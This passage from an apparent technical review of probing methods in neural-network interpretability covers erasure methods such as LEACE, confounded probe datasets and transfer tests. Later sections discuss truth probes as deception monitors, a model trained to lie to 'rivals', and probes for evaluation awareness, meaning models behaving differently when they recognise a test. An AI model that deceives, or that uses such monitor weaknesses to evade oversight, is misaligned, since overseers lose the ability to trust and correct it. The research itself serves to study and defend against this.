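| Dependency label (a word's grammatical role) | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity (person, place and so on) | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

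Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of readable information that BERT doesn't use at this point. A probe finds the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but removing that information didn't hurt BERT's predictions. Removing part-of-speech information hurt them much more than removing random directions did. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words and removed information about the 12 tags, BERT's accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. BERT often replaced small grammatical words with words of another kind, such as "rotate" for "and", which is the sort of specific error that Harding's condition on use requires.

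Elazar and colleagues also found almost no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and the damage from removing it (a rank correlation of about 0.09 in magnitude, p = 0.87). Joshi and colleagues cite this result, but it is weaker than it sounds, because with six properties a rank correlation has to reach nearly 0.9 to be significant at the usual threshold. The properties also rank in the same order by damage as by number of directions removed, from dependency labels (the most) to phrase ends (the fewest), so the damage may partly measure how much of the activation was left. The rank correlation calculated from the table is about 0.6 if we count only the damage beyond that of random removal, which is not significant either. The phrase-boundary result is better evidence than the correlation.

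The results for dependency labels are hard to interpret because the procedure removed 738 directions from BERT's activations, which have only 768 dimensions, although many of these directions may overlap. As a check, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the word-prediction step and trained it further. Accuracy recovered to 97% for the 12 part-of-speech tags but only to 74% for dependency labels, so the procedure had removed much more than the dependency labels.

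### More precise removal

Projecting out one probe after another is wasteful because a simple condition determines when linear probes fail. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that the best linear probe does no better than a constant guess, measured by expected cross-entropy, exactly when every class has the same mean activation.

One half of the proof uses the fact that cross-entropy is a convex function of a linear probe's scores, so the probe's average loss on a class is at least its loss on the class's mean activation. If all classes have the same mean, the probe can therefore do no better than it would by giving the same guess every time.

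It is therefore enough to remove the directions along which the class means differ, and k classes have at most k − 1 of these. The method, also called LEACE, does this with the smallest possible average change to the activations:

h′ = h − W⁺PW(h − μ).

μ is the mean activation, and W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions. P projects onto the directions along which the rescaled class means differ, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For 18 part-of-speech tags, LEACE removed 17 independent dimensions from BERT's activations. The older procedure removed 360, and afterwards probes could still do better than guessing the most common tag.

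Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the BERT experiment for three of the six properties. Mean projection is a simpler method that also removes differences between class means. Before removal, BERT's word accuracy was again 94.1%. The table shows its accuracy after removal, with the accuracy after removing the same number of random directions in brackets.

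| Method | Dependency label | Part of speech, 45 tags | Part of speech, 12 tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original procedure | 8.7% (4.7%) | 14.6% (4.9%) | 73.0% (90.2%) |
| Mean projection | 79.5% (94.0%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 86.9% (94.1%) |
| LEACE | 86.8% (93.7%) | 71.0% (94.0%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

With the original procedure, random removal did more harm than targeted removal for two of the properties. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues conclude that the procedure can't establish a causal link in these cases. The control was probably flawed. For dependency labels, it removed 779 random directions from a 768-dimensional space, which almost certainly leaves nothing. The directions found by successive probes overlapped, so removing them left part of the space intact.

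With the newer methods, removing any of the tested properties hurts performance more than removing random directions, but much less than the original procedure suggested. Removing dependency labels lowers performance by 7 points with LEACE, compared with 85 under the original procedure. These figures come from single runs, though the researchers say repeated runs gave similar results. They couldn't obtain the data for phrase boundaries and named entities, so nobody has checked phrase boundaries, the most interesting case, with the newer methods. The phrase result probably doesn't depend on the removal method, however, because a blunt method did no harm there and a gentler one is unlikely to do any.

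LEACE also changed the estimate of where BERT uses part-of-speech information. When Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase this information from one layer at a time, the damage was small up to layer 8 and largest at layer 11, whereas the older procedure did the most damage at layer 6. The layer where LEACE did the most damage comes after the layers from which linear probes read parts of speech best.

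### Selective units in image networks

A probe gives each unit a weight, which seems to show how much that unit matters. In image networks, probes tend to give more weight to selective units, which respond much more to one class of image than to the others. *Much Easier Said Than Done* (Hayne et al., 2022) tested whether the networks depend on these units by removing groups of units from AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101 and measuring the loss in performance.

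Removing highly selective units did little or no damage. The units that probes identified were only weakly related to the units whose removal did damage. Selectivity combined with a unit's average activity predicted the damage better. This makes sense because setting a unit to zero changes very little if its activity was already close to zero, however selective it is. Hayne and colleagues suggest that linear probes work as well as they do because the units they pick partly overlap with the ones that matter.

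### A truth probe taken apart

A recent study of a language model also found that weights alone are a poor guide to what matters. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements and instructed it to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly. At layer 20, a probe direction w from earlier work separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. To see what the probe relied on, the researchers decomposed the activations with a sparse autoencoder of 16,384 features, each with its own direction dᵢ and activation fᵢ. They ranked these features in two ways:

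- **By the probe:** the size of w·dᵢ, which is how closely a feature's direction aligns with the probe's.
- **By the output:** how fast the difference between the model's scores for "True" and "False" changes with fᵢ, averaged over the statements. This is a gradient, so it describes the effect of a tiny change.

The top 100 features in the two rankings had 12 in common, far more than the 0.6 expected by chance. But the other 88 of the probe's top 100 features were not among the 100 that the answer was most sensitive to.

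The researchers then removed features by subtracting fᵢdᵢ from the activations. Removing 16 features that were high in both rankings flipped the model's answer on 13% of statements, and removing 54 flipped it on 27%. Removing the same number of features that were high only in the probe's ranking flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the flips weren't a sign that it had stopped doing the task. When the researchers ranked the features on half of the statements and removed them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12% for features high in both rankings and 9% for those high only in the probe's.

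This comparison is partly rigged, because features chosen for their influence on the output should have more influence when someone removes them. But that can't explain everything, as a comparison of sets of 16 features shows:

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
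| Highest in the probe's ranking | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest in the output's ranking | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the features with the steepest gradients flipped fewer answers than removing the ones high in both rankings. If a feature is hardly ever active, there is usually nothing to remove, however steep its gradient.

The first row fits what Hayne and colleagues found about average activity. A feature contributes its activation times its alignment with the probe, fᵢ × (w·dᵢ), to the probe's score. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and an activation of 0.1 therefore contributes 0.09, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and an activation of 5 contributes 1.5. Ranking by alignment alone still puts the first feature higher. When Tiwari and colleagues selected features using both alignment and activation, the probe became a much better guide to what influences the answer.

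Removing this whole probe direction flipped 18% of the answers, so the model does use it, unlike x2. The study supports the narrower conclusion that a probe's largest weights don't identify the features responsible for its effect, and it covers only one model, one layer, one autoencoder and one task. Removing these features also didn't make the model honest. In one set of 800 statements, 86 of the 90 flips went from "True" to "False", and the share of factually correct answers fell from 40% to 33%.

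### Why a sparse probe can pick different neurons

Some researchers train a sparse probe, which uses only a few neurons, and then say that the behaviour is located in those neurons. Training penalises the sizes of the probe's weights, so most of them end up at zero. Sparse autoencoders are trained with a similar penalty on their coefficients.

Penalizing the absolute values of a probe's weights is a poor way to find which neurons a network uses when the neurons are correlated. If two neurons always have the same activation, as x1 and x2 did in one probe dataset for the toy network, putting the weight on either one or splitting it between them gives the same predictions and the same penalty. If the second neuron's activation is always 1% larger than the first's, the probe puts all of its weight on the second, because it can make the same predictions with a slightly smaller weight. If the network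 only uses the first neuron, the probe has selected the wrong one. A penalty on the squares of the weights would instead divide the weight almost equally between the two.

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) checked whether this affects "hallucination neurons". Gao and colleagues had reported these in 2025 as a tiny set of neurons that predict and influence whether a model makes things up. Cavus and colleagues asked Gemma 3 4B each question ten times and kept only the questions it got right every time or never. They then trained sparse probes on 348,160 neurons to tell the two kinds of question apart. The probes' AUROC was 0.97 on biomedical questions (using 8 neurons), 0.81 on general trivia (9 neurons), and 0.63 on questions from web searches (4 neurons).

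The probes could predict hallucination, but their choice of neurons was far from unique. Of the 22 selected neurons that Cavus and colleagues examined across the three datasets, 19 had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the probe had left out. Resampling the training data changed the selection, and the average overlap between two selections, measured like the IoU in network dissection, was between 0.45 and 0.69. When the researchers penalised squared weights instead, at most a quarter of the selected neurons remained among the top ones. The probes for biomedical and web questions had no neurons in common, yet the web probe reached an AUROC of 0.81 on the biomedical questions.

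Cavus and colleagues also silenced the selected neurons and concluded that they have a causal effect beyond that of random neurons. The evidence for this is weak. On trivia, the share of correct answers fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, but silencing random neurons in the same layers already lowered it to 48.2%. The significance test compared the silenced model with the normal one, not with the random control. The drop is also odd, since silencing neurons that cause hallucinations should make answers more accurate. A hospital auditing a medical model could reasonably use such a probe as a warning signal, but these results give little reason to expect that switching off those eight neurons would fix the model.

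### Backup pathways and the wrong task

Removing something a network uses may not change its output, for example because the network has a backup. Suppose a toy network copies its input x, which is 0 or 1, into two hidden numbers and outputs the larger one. Setting either number to 0 never changes the output, because the other still holds x. Setting both to 0 makes the output 0 for every input. Someone who removed one number at a time would wrongly conclude that the network used neither.

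This objection makes it hard to prove that a network doesn't use a property, but it doesn't justify inferring use from a probe, because the probe's score would be the same with or without a backup.

When Elazar and colleagues removed the 12 part-of-speech tags from one of BERT's first seven layers, new probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. The later layers may have rebuilt the tags from traces that linear probes can't detect. In the earlier example with two random bits, where z is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, both classes have the mean (0.5, 0.5), so LEACE would remove nothing and the next layer could still compute z.

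*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even a linear score can keep some information after LEACE, because equal class means don't guarantee an AUROC of 0.5. For example, if the negatives score −1, −1 and 2 and every positive scores 0, both classes have a mean of 0, but a positive outranks a negative two times out of three.

Belrose and colleagues made recovery harder by erasing part-of-speech information at every layer, fitting LEACE at each layer to activations that the earlier erasures had changed. For LLaMA 7B, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. For Pythia 12B, it rose from 0.62 to 3.20. That is worse than the 2.66 from guessing tokens by their frequency alone, so the erasure probably damaged more than part-of-speech information in that model.

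The other possibility is that the researcher measured the wrong task. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) describes a unit in an image network that responds to beds. Removing it strongly affected the recognition of bedrooms and hotel rooms, but an average over all kinds of scene could easily hide this effect. The damage to the worst-affected class is a fairer test of a selective unit, but even this is only weakly related to selectivity. The review *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports a correlation between the two with a magnitude of about 0.22.

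The choice of task also seems to explain much of the result for phrase boundaries. Elazar and colleagues removed the information after BERT's last layer, where only a single matrix remains to turn the activation into a word, so no later layer could supply a backup. But predicting a word that BERT can already see is little more than copying. When they hid the word, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions. Removal from a single layer did the most damage at layer 6. BERT therefore seems to make some use of phrase boundaries in its middle layers when it has to guess a missing word, and a probe on the last layer may be detecting what remains of that information.

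## How dataset bias makes a probe measure the wrong property

A probe can score well on a property that the activations don't contain if they do contain a confound, a second property that usually occurs with the labelled one in the probe dataset. A good score therefore doesn't prove that the activations contain the labelled property, let alone that the network uses it.

Suppose a company wants to know whether a network represents complaints. It labels 1,000 customer messages, half of which are complaints. Most complaints come through a web form that puts a reference number at the top, and most other messages arrive as ordinary emails.

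| | Reference number | No reference number |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 475 | 25 |
| Not a complaint | 25 | 475 |

Let z be whether the message is a complaint and s whether it has a reference number. The two agree on a share k = 0.95 of the messages. Suppose the layer encodes only s. The best probe for z then predicts "complaint" exactly when there is a reference number. This is right for 950 of the 1,000 messages, so its accuracy and AUROC are both 0.95. It will do about equally well on held-out messages from the same dataset, because they have the same bias.

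| Probe tested on | Share k on which z and s agree | Accuracy and AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| More messages from the same source | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| A balanced set, with 250 messages in each cell | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Messages after the company moves complaints to email and everything else to the form | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The network and the probe are the same in all three rows, so the score depends only on the dataset. Collecting 100,000 messages instead of 1,000 would only give a more precise estimate of k.

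Someone who sees only the reference number also scores 95%. That is a better baseline for the probe than the usual coin toss, which is misleading here. To reach 99%, a probe would need information beyond s. The company could also look at only the 50 messages where z and s disagree, where this probe gets every answer wrong. But both checks require the company to have already thought of the reference number.

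The other controls would help less. A control task wouldn't reveal the problem, because this probe has nothing to memorise. An untrained network's activations would probably also contain the reference number, so a probe trained on them might also score close to 95%. That score would suggest that training had little to do with the result, but the company still wouldn't know what the probe was reading.

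### Probes that use a confound they don't need

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, produced this pattern in trained networks. In one experiment, they trained a network to detect whether a sentence contains a number word such as "fifteen", then probed it for sentence length, which they controlled by adding the word "pad" ten times. To get a network that didn't use length, they trained it only on sentences with the same length label.

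The researchers trained the probes on datasets in which length and number words agreed at different rates, k. When k was 0.5, the probe scored about 50%, which correctly indicated that length couldn't be read from the network. The probe's accuracy rose with k. Accuracy also rose with k when they probed for negation words, such as "nobody" and "never", in a network that judged whether one sentence contradicts another. That network had been trained only on sentence pairs without such words.

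Kumar and colleagues prove that a probe can still rely on a confound even when the activations contain the concept itself. Suppose a layer has two numbers, p and m. The first, p, encodes whether a message is a complaint, more strongly for some messages than for others, and m encodes the reference number.

| Message | Complaint | p | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| B | No | −1 | −1 |
| C | Yes | 3 | −1 |
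| D | No | −3 | 1 |

A probe with weights (1, 0) reads only p and classifies all four messages correctly. Its margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest message, is 1. A probe with weights (1, 1)/√2 reads p and m equally and also classifies all four correctly, but its margin is about 1.41. Message A is (1 + 1)/√2 from the boundary, C is (3 − 1)/√2 away, and B and D mirror them. When a boundary can separate the data perfectly, logistic regression trained for long enough without a penalty on its weights moves towards the direction with the largest margin. It would therefore give the reference number half the weight, though this doesn't improve its accuracy on any of the four messages. A new complaint with p = 0.5 and m = −1 would get a negative score and count as "not a complaint".

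A confound can still affect a probe's direction when the dataset is balanced. In this dataset p and m agree in sign for A and B and disagree for C and D, so k is 0.5, and by this measure the dataset is perfectly balanced. But the confound agrees with the label on the two messages closest to the boundary, which determine the margin, so it affects the probe's direction.

This also affects amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues used to test whether BERT relies on a property. Projecting out the probe direction (1, 1)/√2 moves message A from (1, 1) to (0, 0). A later layer that uses only m loses the reference number for this message, and its output gets worse. The researcher would wrongly conclude that the network was using the information about complaints. Kumar and colleagues observed this kind of damage in classifiers they had trained not to use the concept. In the contradiction task,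 repeated removal reduced accuracy to chance for every value of k they tried above 0.5. In two tasks with tweets, accuracy fell below 60%.

They suggest a score for how much a probe relies on a confound:

|1 − a / a*|

where a is the probe's accuracy on the minority group, the examples on which the label and the confound disagree, and a* is the accuracy there of a probe trained on data in which the confound never varies. The complaint probe has a = 0. A probe trained only on messages without reference numbers would have to guess, so a* = 0.5, and the score is 1. Calculating this again requires labels for the confound.

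### Horse detectors trained without horses

In natural photographs, nobody labels everything that tends to appear alongside a horse, so k is unknown. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested how far a probe can get on these accompaniments alone. They used ResNet-50 and 148 kinds of object from the Broden dataset, and followed the same steps for each object:

1. Train a probe on 50 photographs with a horse and 50 without.
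2. Run it on further photographs without horses, and collect 50 that it wrongly classifies as having one.
3. Train a second probe with these false positives as its "horse" examples.
4. Test both probes on new photographs with and without horses.

The ordinary probes averaged 81% accuracy. The probes trained without any correct examples of their object reached 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. The two concept vectors for the same object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", objects that often appear in the same rooms.

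Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from spurious correlations, but the experiment doesn't quite establish this. The ordinary probe picked the false positives, so they share whatever features it responds to, and the second vector, trained on them, was bound to resemble the first. Those features could include parts of the concept. For example, cows and horses both have four legs and a hairy coat, so a probe that learned "horse" from cows would be detecting more than the pasture around them. The 74% result does show that a probe can score fairly well without being trained on a single correct positive example.

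In a more direct test, they replaced everything around the object with a random picture, and the ordinary probes' accuracy fell from 83% to 55%. Part of this drop could have come from the network processing cut-and-paste pictures poorly. However, the accuracy of probes trained to match the object's outline fell only from 63% to 59%, so probes could still get information about the object from the altered pictures. They also mapped which parts of a picture contributed to a probe's score. The "car" probe responded to stretches of road, and the "building" probe often responded to the upper corners, possibly because sky there indicates an outdoor scene.

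### Two labels that agree on every example

The ambiguity is worst when k is exactly 1. Some researchers have proposed using truth probes to monitor models for deception. They train a probe to read the true answer from a model's activations while the model is honest, then apply it when the model may be lying. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that a below-chance score on the lies does not necessarily mean the model has learned to hide what it knows.

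In Jayabahu's game, the prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and then someone asks for it. The model should give the true bit to an ally and the opposite bit to a rival. So in every conversation with an ally, the true bit is the same as the answer the game prescribes.

Suppose we train one probe on ally conversations to predict the true bit and a second to predict the prescribed answer. Both receive the same activations and the same labels, so they end up with the same weights. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*. We can't tell which of the two properties the probe measures by collecting more ally conversations or by testing it on held-out ones.

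With rivals, the two labels are always opposites. Swapping the labels turns around every pair that the AUROC counts, so

AUROC(prescribed answer) = 1 − AUROC(true bit),

with ties counted as half. For example, suppose two rival conversations with a true bit of 1 score 0.2 and 0.6, and two with a true bit of 0 score 0.5 and 0.9. For the true bit, only one of the four pairs is in the right order (0.6 above 0.5), so the AUROC is 0.25. For the prescribed answer, the other three pairs are in the right order, and the AUROC is 0.75. A truth probe that does very badly on rival conversations is therefore a very good probe for the prescribed answer.

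Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it answered falsely in every rival conversation tested. The answers used a letter code that changed each time, so neither label matched a particular output token. At the final layer, a probe trained only on ally conversations had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit, averaged over three training runs. A probe trained on both ally and rival conversations, with the true bit as its label, scored 1.000 in all three runs. The model had therefore not erased the true bit, despite the first probe's near-zero score.

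The comparison isn't quite fair, because the mixed probe had 700 training examples and the ally probe had only about 350. Jayabahu didn't test the probes with equal numbers of examples, so it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from separating the labels. By the argument above, though, even with twice as many ally conversations, the data would still have supported both names equally well.

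Perfect aliasing doesn't determine which property the probe will follow outside its training data. Two other models in the study gave all rivals the same answer whatever the bit was. The probes trained on their ally conversations didn't reverse, and scored 0.815 and 0.969 for the true bit. Jayabahu also tested two probes on Llama 3.1 8B under a single system prompt, one trained under that prompt and the other under a different one. Both classified the held-out ally conversations perfectly, but on the same rival conversations their AUROCs were 0.080 and 0.986. Validating them only on honest answers would not have revealed this difference.

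The prompt states the bit, so later layers could simply keep a copy, and the mixed probe may be reading that copy rather than what the model "knows". Jayabahu partly addresses this with a version in which the model has to work out the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. In that version, a mixed probe on a Gemma model that had been told to deceive rivals stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, so the probe wasn't reading a word copied from the prompt. Mixed training also needs labelled examples of the model deceiving someone, which people monitoring a model that nobody has caught lying don't have.

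### Evaluation awareness or the look of a benchmark

Researchers also use probes to study *evaluation awareness*, a language model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, safety evaluations will be too optimistic. Researchers usually train a probe to separate benchmark questions from messages that people have sent to chatbots. Benchmark questions often follow a rigid template, such as a question with four lettered options, and chat messages rarely do. So the probe could be detecting the template rather than whether the model recognises a test.

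Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated a prompt's source from its format with a 2×2 design, in which prompts from tests and from ordinary use each appear in both benchmark and casual format. The ordinary prompts were opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. Devbunova used another language model, DeepSeek-V3, to rewrite some of these as benchmark questions. The casual test prompts were the opening lines of conversations in MuTual, a dataset for testing reasoning about dialogue.

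A standard probe on Llama 3.1 8B was trained only on benchmark questions and ordinary chat messages, matched for length. A second probe was trained on all four groups. The table shows the share of prompts each probe classified as a test.

| Prompts | Correct label | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Test | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from MuTual | Test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
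| ShareGPT messages | Ordinary use | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ShareGPT messages in benchmark format | Ordinary use | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's false positive rate of 94.5% is what the complaint example predicts. Format matched the label on every training example but on none of the rewritten messages, so the probe misclassified nearly all of the rewrites. Formal language doesn't seem to be the cause, because rewriting the ShareGPT messages in an academic tone without a template produced almost no false positives. The rate was initially 55% to 70% because some rewrites contained a filled-in answer. Removing these answers raised it to about 94%.

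Devbunova concludes that the probe trained on all four groups learned the underlying concept of a test. This is the study's weakest point, because the design broke the link between label and format but left label linked to source. Both groups of ordinary prompts come from ShareGPT, even after rewriting, and no test prompt does, so a probe that had learned only to recognise ShareGPT's subject matter could produce the results in the last column. DeepSeek-V3 also rewrote only ordinary prompts, so multiple choice in DeepSeek's style would be another good clue that a prompt is ordinary.

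The MuTual results make this worry more serious, because the opening line of a conversation, without the rest of the dialogue or a question about it, gives a model little evidence that it is being tested. The standard probe's 0% may correctly reflect what Llama represents, and the other probe's 100% looks more like recognition of the dataset. The two columns also aren't directly comparable, since the second probe trained on examples from all four groups and the standard probe trained on only two.

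Devbunova also ran both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, which researchers use to test whether models refuse harmful requests. Both probes classified all of them as ordinary use. This result doesn't support the idea that the second probe detects tests in general, though Llama may not represent these prompts as tests. The 94.5% is good evidence for Devbunova's claim that the standard method can't isolate evaluation awareness. Devbunova doesn't claim that models lack it.

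### Three benchmarks for three kinds of reasoning

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) examined a similar problem in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* and drew too strong a conclusion. They asked whether Alibaba's open model Qwen3-14B has distinct representations for deduction (applying a rule), induction (generalising from cases) and abduction (finding the best explanation). For each type, they took 250 questions from a different benchmark. A linear probe at layer 32 of 40 predicted the reasoning type with 100% accuracy.

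They then tried to remove the influence of format by *residualising* the activations. They used a regression to predict each activation from the possible confounds, subtracted the prediction, and trained a new probe on what was left. The confounds were the question's source benchmark, its number of answer options and the length of the model's response. The new probe scored about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%. They concluded that format explained all of the original result.

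However, every deductive question came from one benchmark, every inductive question from another and every abductive question from a third. Source and type of reasoning are therefore the same label. A regression on the source predicts the average activation for each benchmark, so what remains is roughly

h′ = h − (average activation of the questions with the same label).

Each type of reasoning now has the same average activation, zero. Belrose and colleagues proved that a linear probe can then do no better than a constant guess. Suppose that Qwen had a perfect "reasoning neuron", with an activation of 1 for deduction, 2 for induction and 3 for abduction. Subtracting each type's average would leave an activation of 0 on every question. The probe's accuracy would fall to chance whatever Qwen represents, so the fall isn't evidence that the probe relied on format.

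Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that including the source may remove genuine signal. They suggest removing only the number of options and the response length, but leave this to future work. Their other results don't settle the question either:

- **Number of options.** The abductive questions had two options and the others four. The researchers report that a probe given only this number scored 33.3%, and take this as a sign that the number helps. But 33.3% is chance. A sensible rule would call every two-option question abductive, guess on the rest, and get about two thirds right. When they kept only the questions with four options, the probe still separated deduction from induction almost perfectly, so the number of options can't be the full explanation.
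- **Written reasoning.** The researchers compared each of Qwen's written answers with descriptions of the three types. The closest description matched the intended type 42.5% of the time. They call this only slightly above chance, but with several hundred answers, a gap of 9 points is too large to be luck. It could reflect a real difference in reasoning, or just a difference in the wording of the questions.
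- **Steering.** Pushing the activations from one type towards another corrected 40% of a set of wrong answers, compared with 32% for random directions. The test used at most 15 questions, far too few to detect a moderate effect.

The original 100% score is also not evidence about reasoning, since a probe that recognised each benchmark's vocabulary would score the same. The claim that Qwen has distinct representations for the three types is therefore untested, though it could still be true. Testing it would require deductive, inductive and abductive questions from the same source and in the same format.

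### Remedies in the design of the dataset

All of these remedies try to separate the concept from the confound, and a small model shows how they differ. Let z and s each be 1 or −1, with both values equally common, and let the activation be

h = z·a + s·b,

where a is the direction of the concept and b the direction of the confound. A simple way to find the concept's direction is to subtract the average activation of the negatives from that of the positives. If z and s agree on a share k of the examples, the difference is

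2a + 2(2k − 1)b.

At k = 0.95 this is 2a + 1.8b, so the direction contains almost as much of the confound as of the concept.

**Crossed designs** include every combination of concept and confound equally often. Then k is 0.5, the second term disappears, and the difference is 2a. Balancing the 1,000 customer messages this way would leave only 100, because the two rarest combinations have 25 messages each. Crossing more confounds quickly becomes impractical, since one concept and five confounds with two values each give 64 combinations, some of which may hardly occur in real text. When researchers create the missing examples, as Devbunova did, the way they create them can become a new confound.

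A **minimal pair** is two inputs that differ only in the concept. If both have the same s, subtracting one activation from the other cancels s·b and again leaves 2a. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) instructs its interpretability agent to write 25 pairs of sentences that differ in only one token, such as a word that indicates gender. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds a probe from 16 pairs of prompts that share a task, one framed as a request for help and the other as a test or benchmark. Both prompts in a pair come from the same source, which avoids the problem with ShareGPT. The paper then tries the probe on four other datasets.

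A minimal pair is stronger than a crossed design because it cancels whatever its two inputs have in common, including properties nobody has listed. But changing a word always changes more than the concept. If one prompt in each pair mentions a benchmark and the other doesn't, the probe could detect the word "benchmark" instead. Models may also recognise tests that aren't labelled as tests, and pairs like these would miss that. Kumar and colleagues similarly argue that altered examples in general help only if they are diverse enough to cover every aspect of the concept.

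**Residualising** works on the activations and doesn't need new inputs. In the small model, subtracting everything that s predicts leaves

(z − (2k − 1)s)·a.

Residualising removes the confound's direction, but it also removes part of the concept. At k = 0.95, the concept's strength falls from 1 to 0.1 on examples where z and s agree, and rises to 1.9 on the few where they disagree. With any realistic amount of noise, the concept would become hard to detect in 95% of the dataset. At k = 1, nothing is left, as in the study of reasoning. Residualising therefore depends on the rare examples where z and s disagree, which a crossed design would collect more of. A linear regression also leaves traces of the confound that only a nonlinear probe can detect.

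Taking all the examples from a single source removes differences between datasets. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) used one language model and one prompt to write all the examples for a concept, to avoid patterns that give away the label. It also reports that limiting the size of the probe made little difference and that randomising the training data sharply lowered the probe's performance. These checks show that the probe isn't just memorising, but they can't rule out confounds in the examples, because a language model may write more cautiously or at greater length about one side of a concept than the other.

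| Remedy | What it needs | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed design | A labelled confound and examples of every combination | Any property that nobody crossed, including signs of rewriting |
| Minimal pairs | A way to change the concept and little else | Whatever changes along with the concept |
| Residualising | A measured confound that sometimes disagrees with the label | Loss of the concept itself, and nonlinear traces of the confound |
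| A single source | One process that can produce all the examples | Habits of that process that differ between the labels |

None of these methods guarantees that a probe measures the intended property, for the reason Jayabahu gives. Suppose a researcher has crossed format, matched length and taken every example from one source. If some other property still agrees with the label on every example, a probe trained for the concept is the same as one trained for that property. A crossed design or a regression needs a list of confounds, and the researcher can't tell from the dataset which ones the list leaves out.

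Randomisation comes closest to a general solution. In Jayabahu's game, the secret bit is random, so it has no systematic connection with anything fixed before the bit is drawn. A researcher who writes the inputs can toss a coin to choose which version of each base text to use. On average, this balances the topic, style and length of the base texts, even if nobody thought to measure them. It doesn't balance the words that express the concept, since those appear only after the coin toss. Researchers also can't randomise labels that come from real events, such as whether a customer was complaining or a user was running a test.

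People are therefore most likely to discover an unsuspected confound by accident, when they run the probe on data from a source that wasn't used to build it. The company in the complaint example might not have noticed the reference numbers until it changed its web form and the probe's accuracy fell to 5%.

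## Whether a direction keeps its meaning on new data

A researcher can look for confounds deliberately by running a transfer test. She fits a direction on one dataset, then scores it, unchanged, on a second dataset that labels the same property but comes from a different source. This is stricter than a held-out test, because held-out examples come from the same source as the training examples.

Testing a probe on new datasets can rule out confounds that are specific to one dataset, but not those that all the datasets share. Suppose the complaint probe uses only the reference number. Transcripts of phone calls have no reference numbers, so its AUROC on them would fall to 0.5. A high AUROC on the transcripts would therefore rule out the reference number as the explanation. But if complaints tend to be longer in both sources, a probe that uses only length will do well on both.

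For some properties, such as truth, it is hard to avoid confounds that the original and new datasets share. A true statement is usually more probable as text than a false one, and it is usually the answer an assistant would give. Both still hold when the topic changes from cities to chemistry. Researchers have also tested truth more than any other property, because a probe that could detect whether a model treats a statement as true would work as a lie detector.

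### True statements, false statements and negation

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) collected simple true and false statements about topics such as the locations of cities and the English translations of Spanish words. To find a direction, they subtracted the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones, a method they called mass-mean probing. They found linear structure across several such datasets and concluded that large enough language models represent the truth of these statements linearly. Earlier the same year, Levinstein and Herrmann had shown that existing truth probes could fail on simple negated statements, such as "Paris is not in Italy". Bürger and co-authors (2024) explained this failure by proposing that models represent truth in two dimensions instead of one.

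A small model shows how negation can defeat a truth probe. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, let p be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one, and let the activation be

h = t·a + t·p·b,

where a and b are perpendicular directions of length 1 and 2. In a dataset of affirmative statements, p is always 1 and the difference of means is 2(a + b). A true affirmative statement then scores 2 × (1 + 4) = 10 on this direction. A true negated statement scores 2 × (1 − 4) = −6, and a false one scores 6, so the ranking of negated statements is perfectly reversed. In this model, the direction would still transfer from affirmative statements about cities to affirmative statements about anything else. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels the second term and leaves 2a, which works for both.

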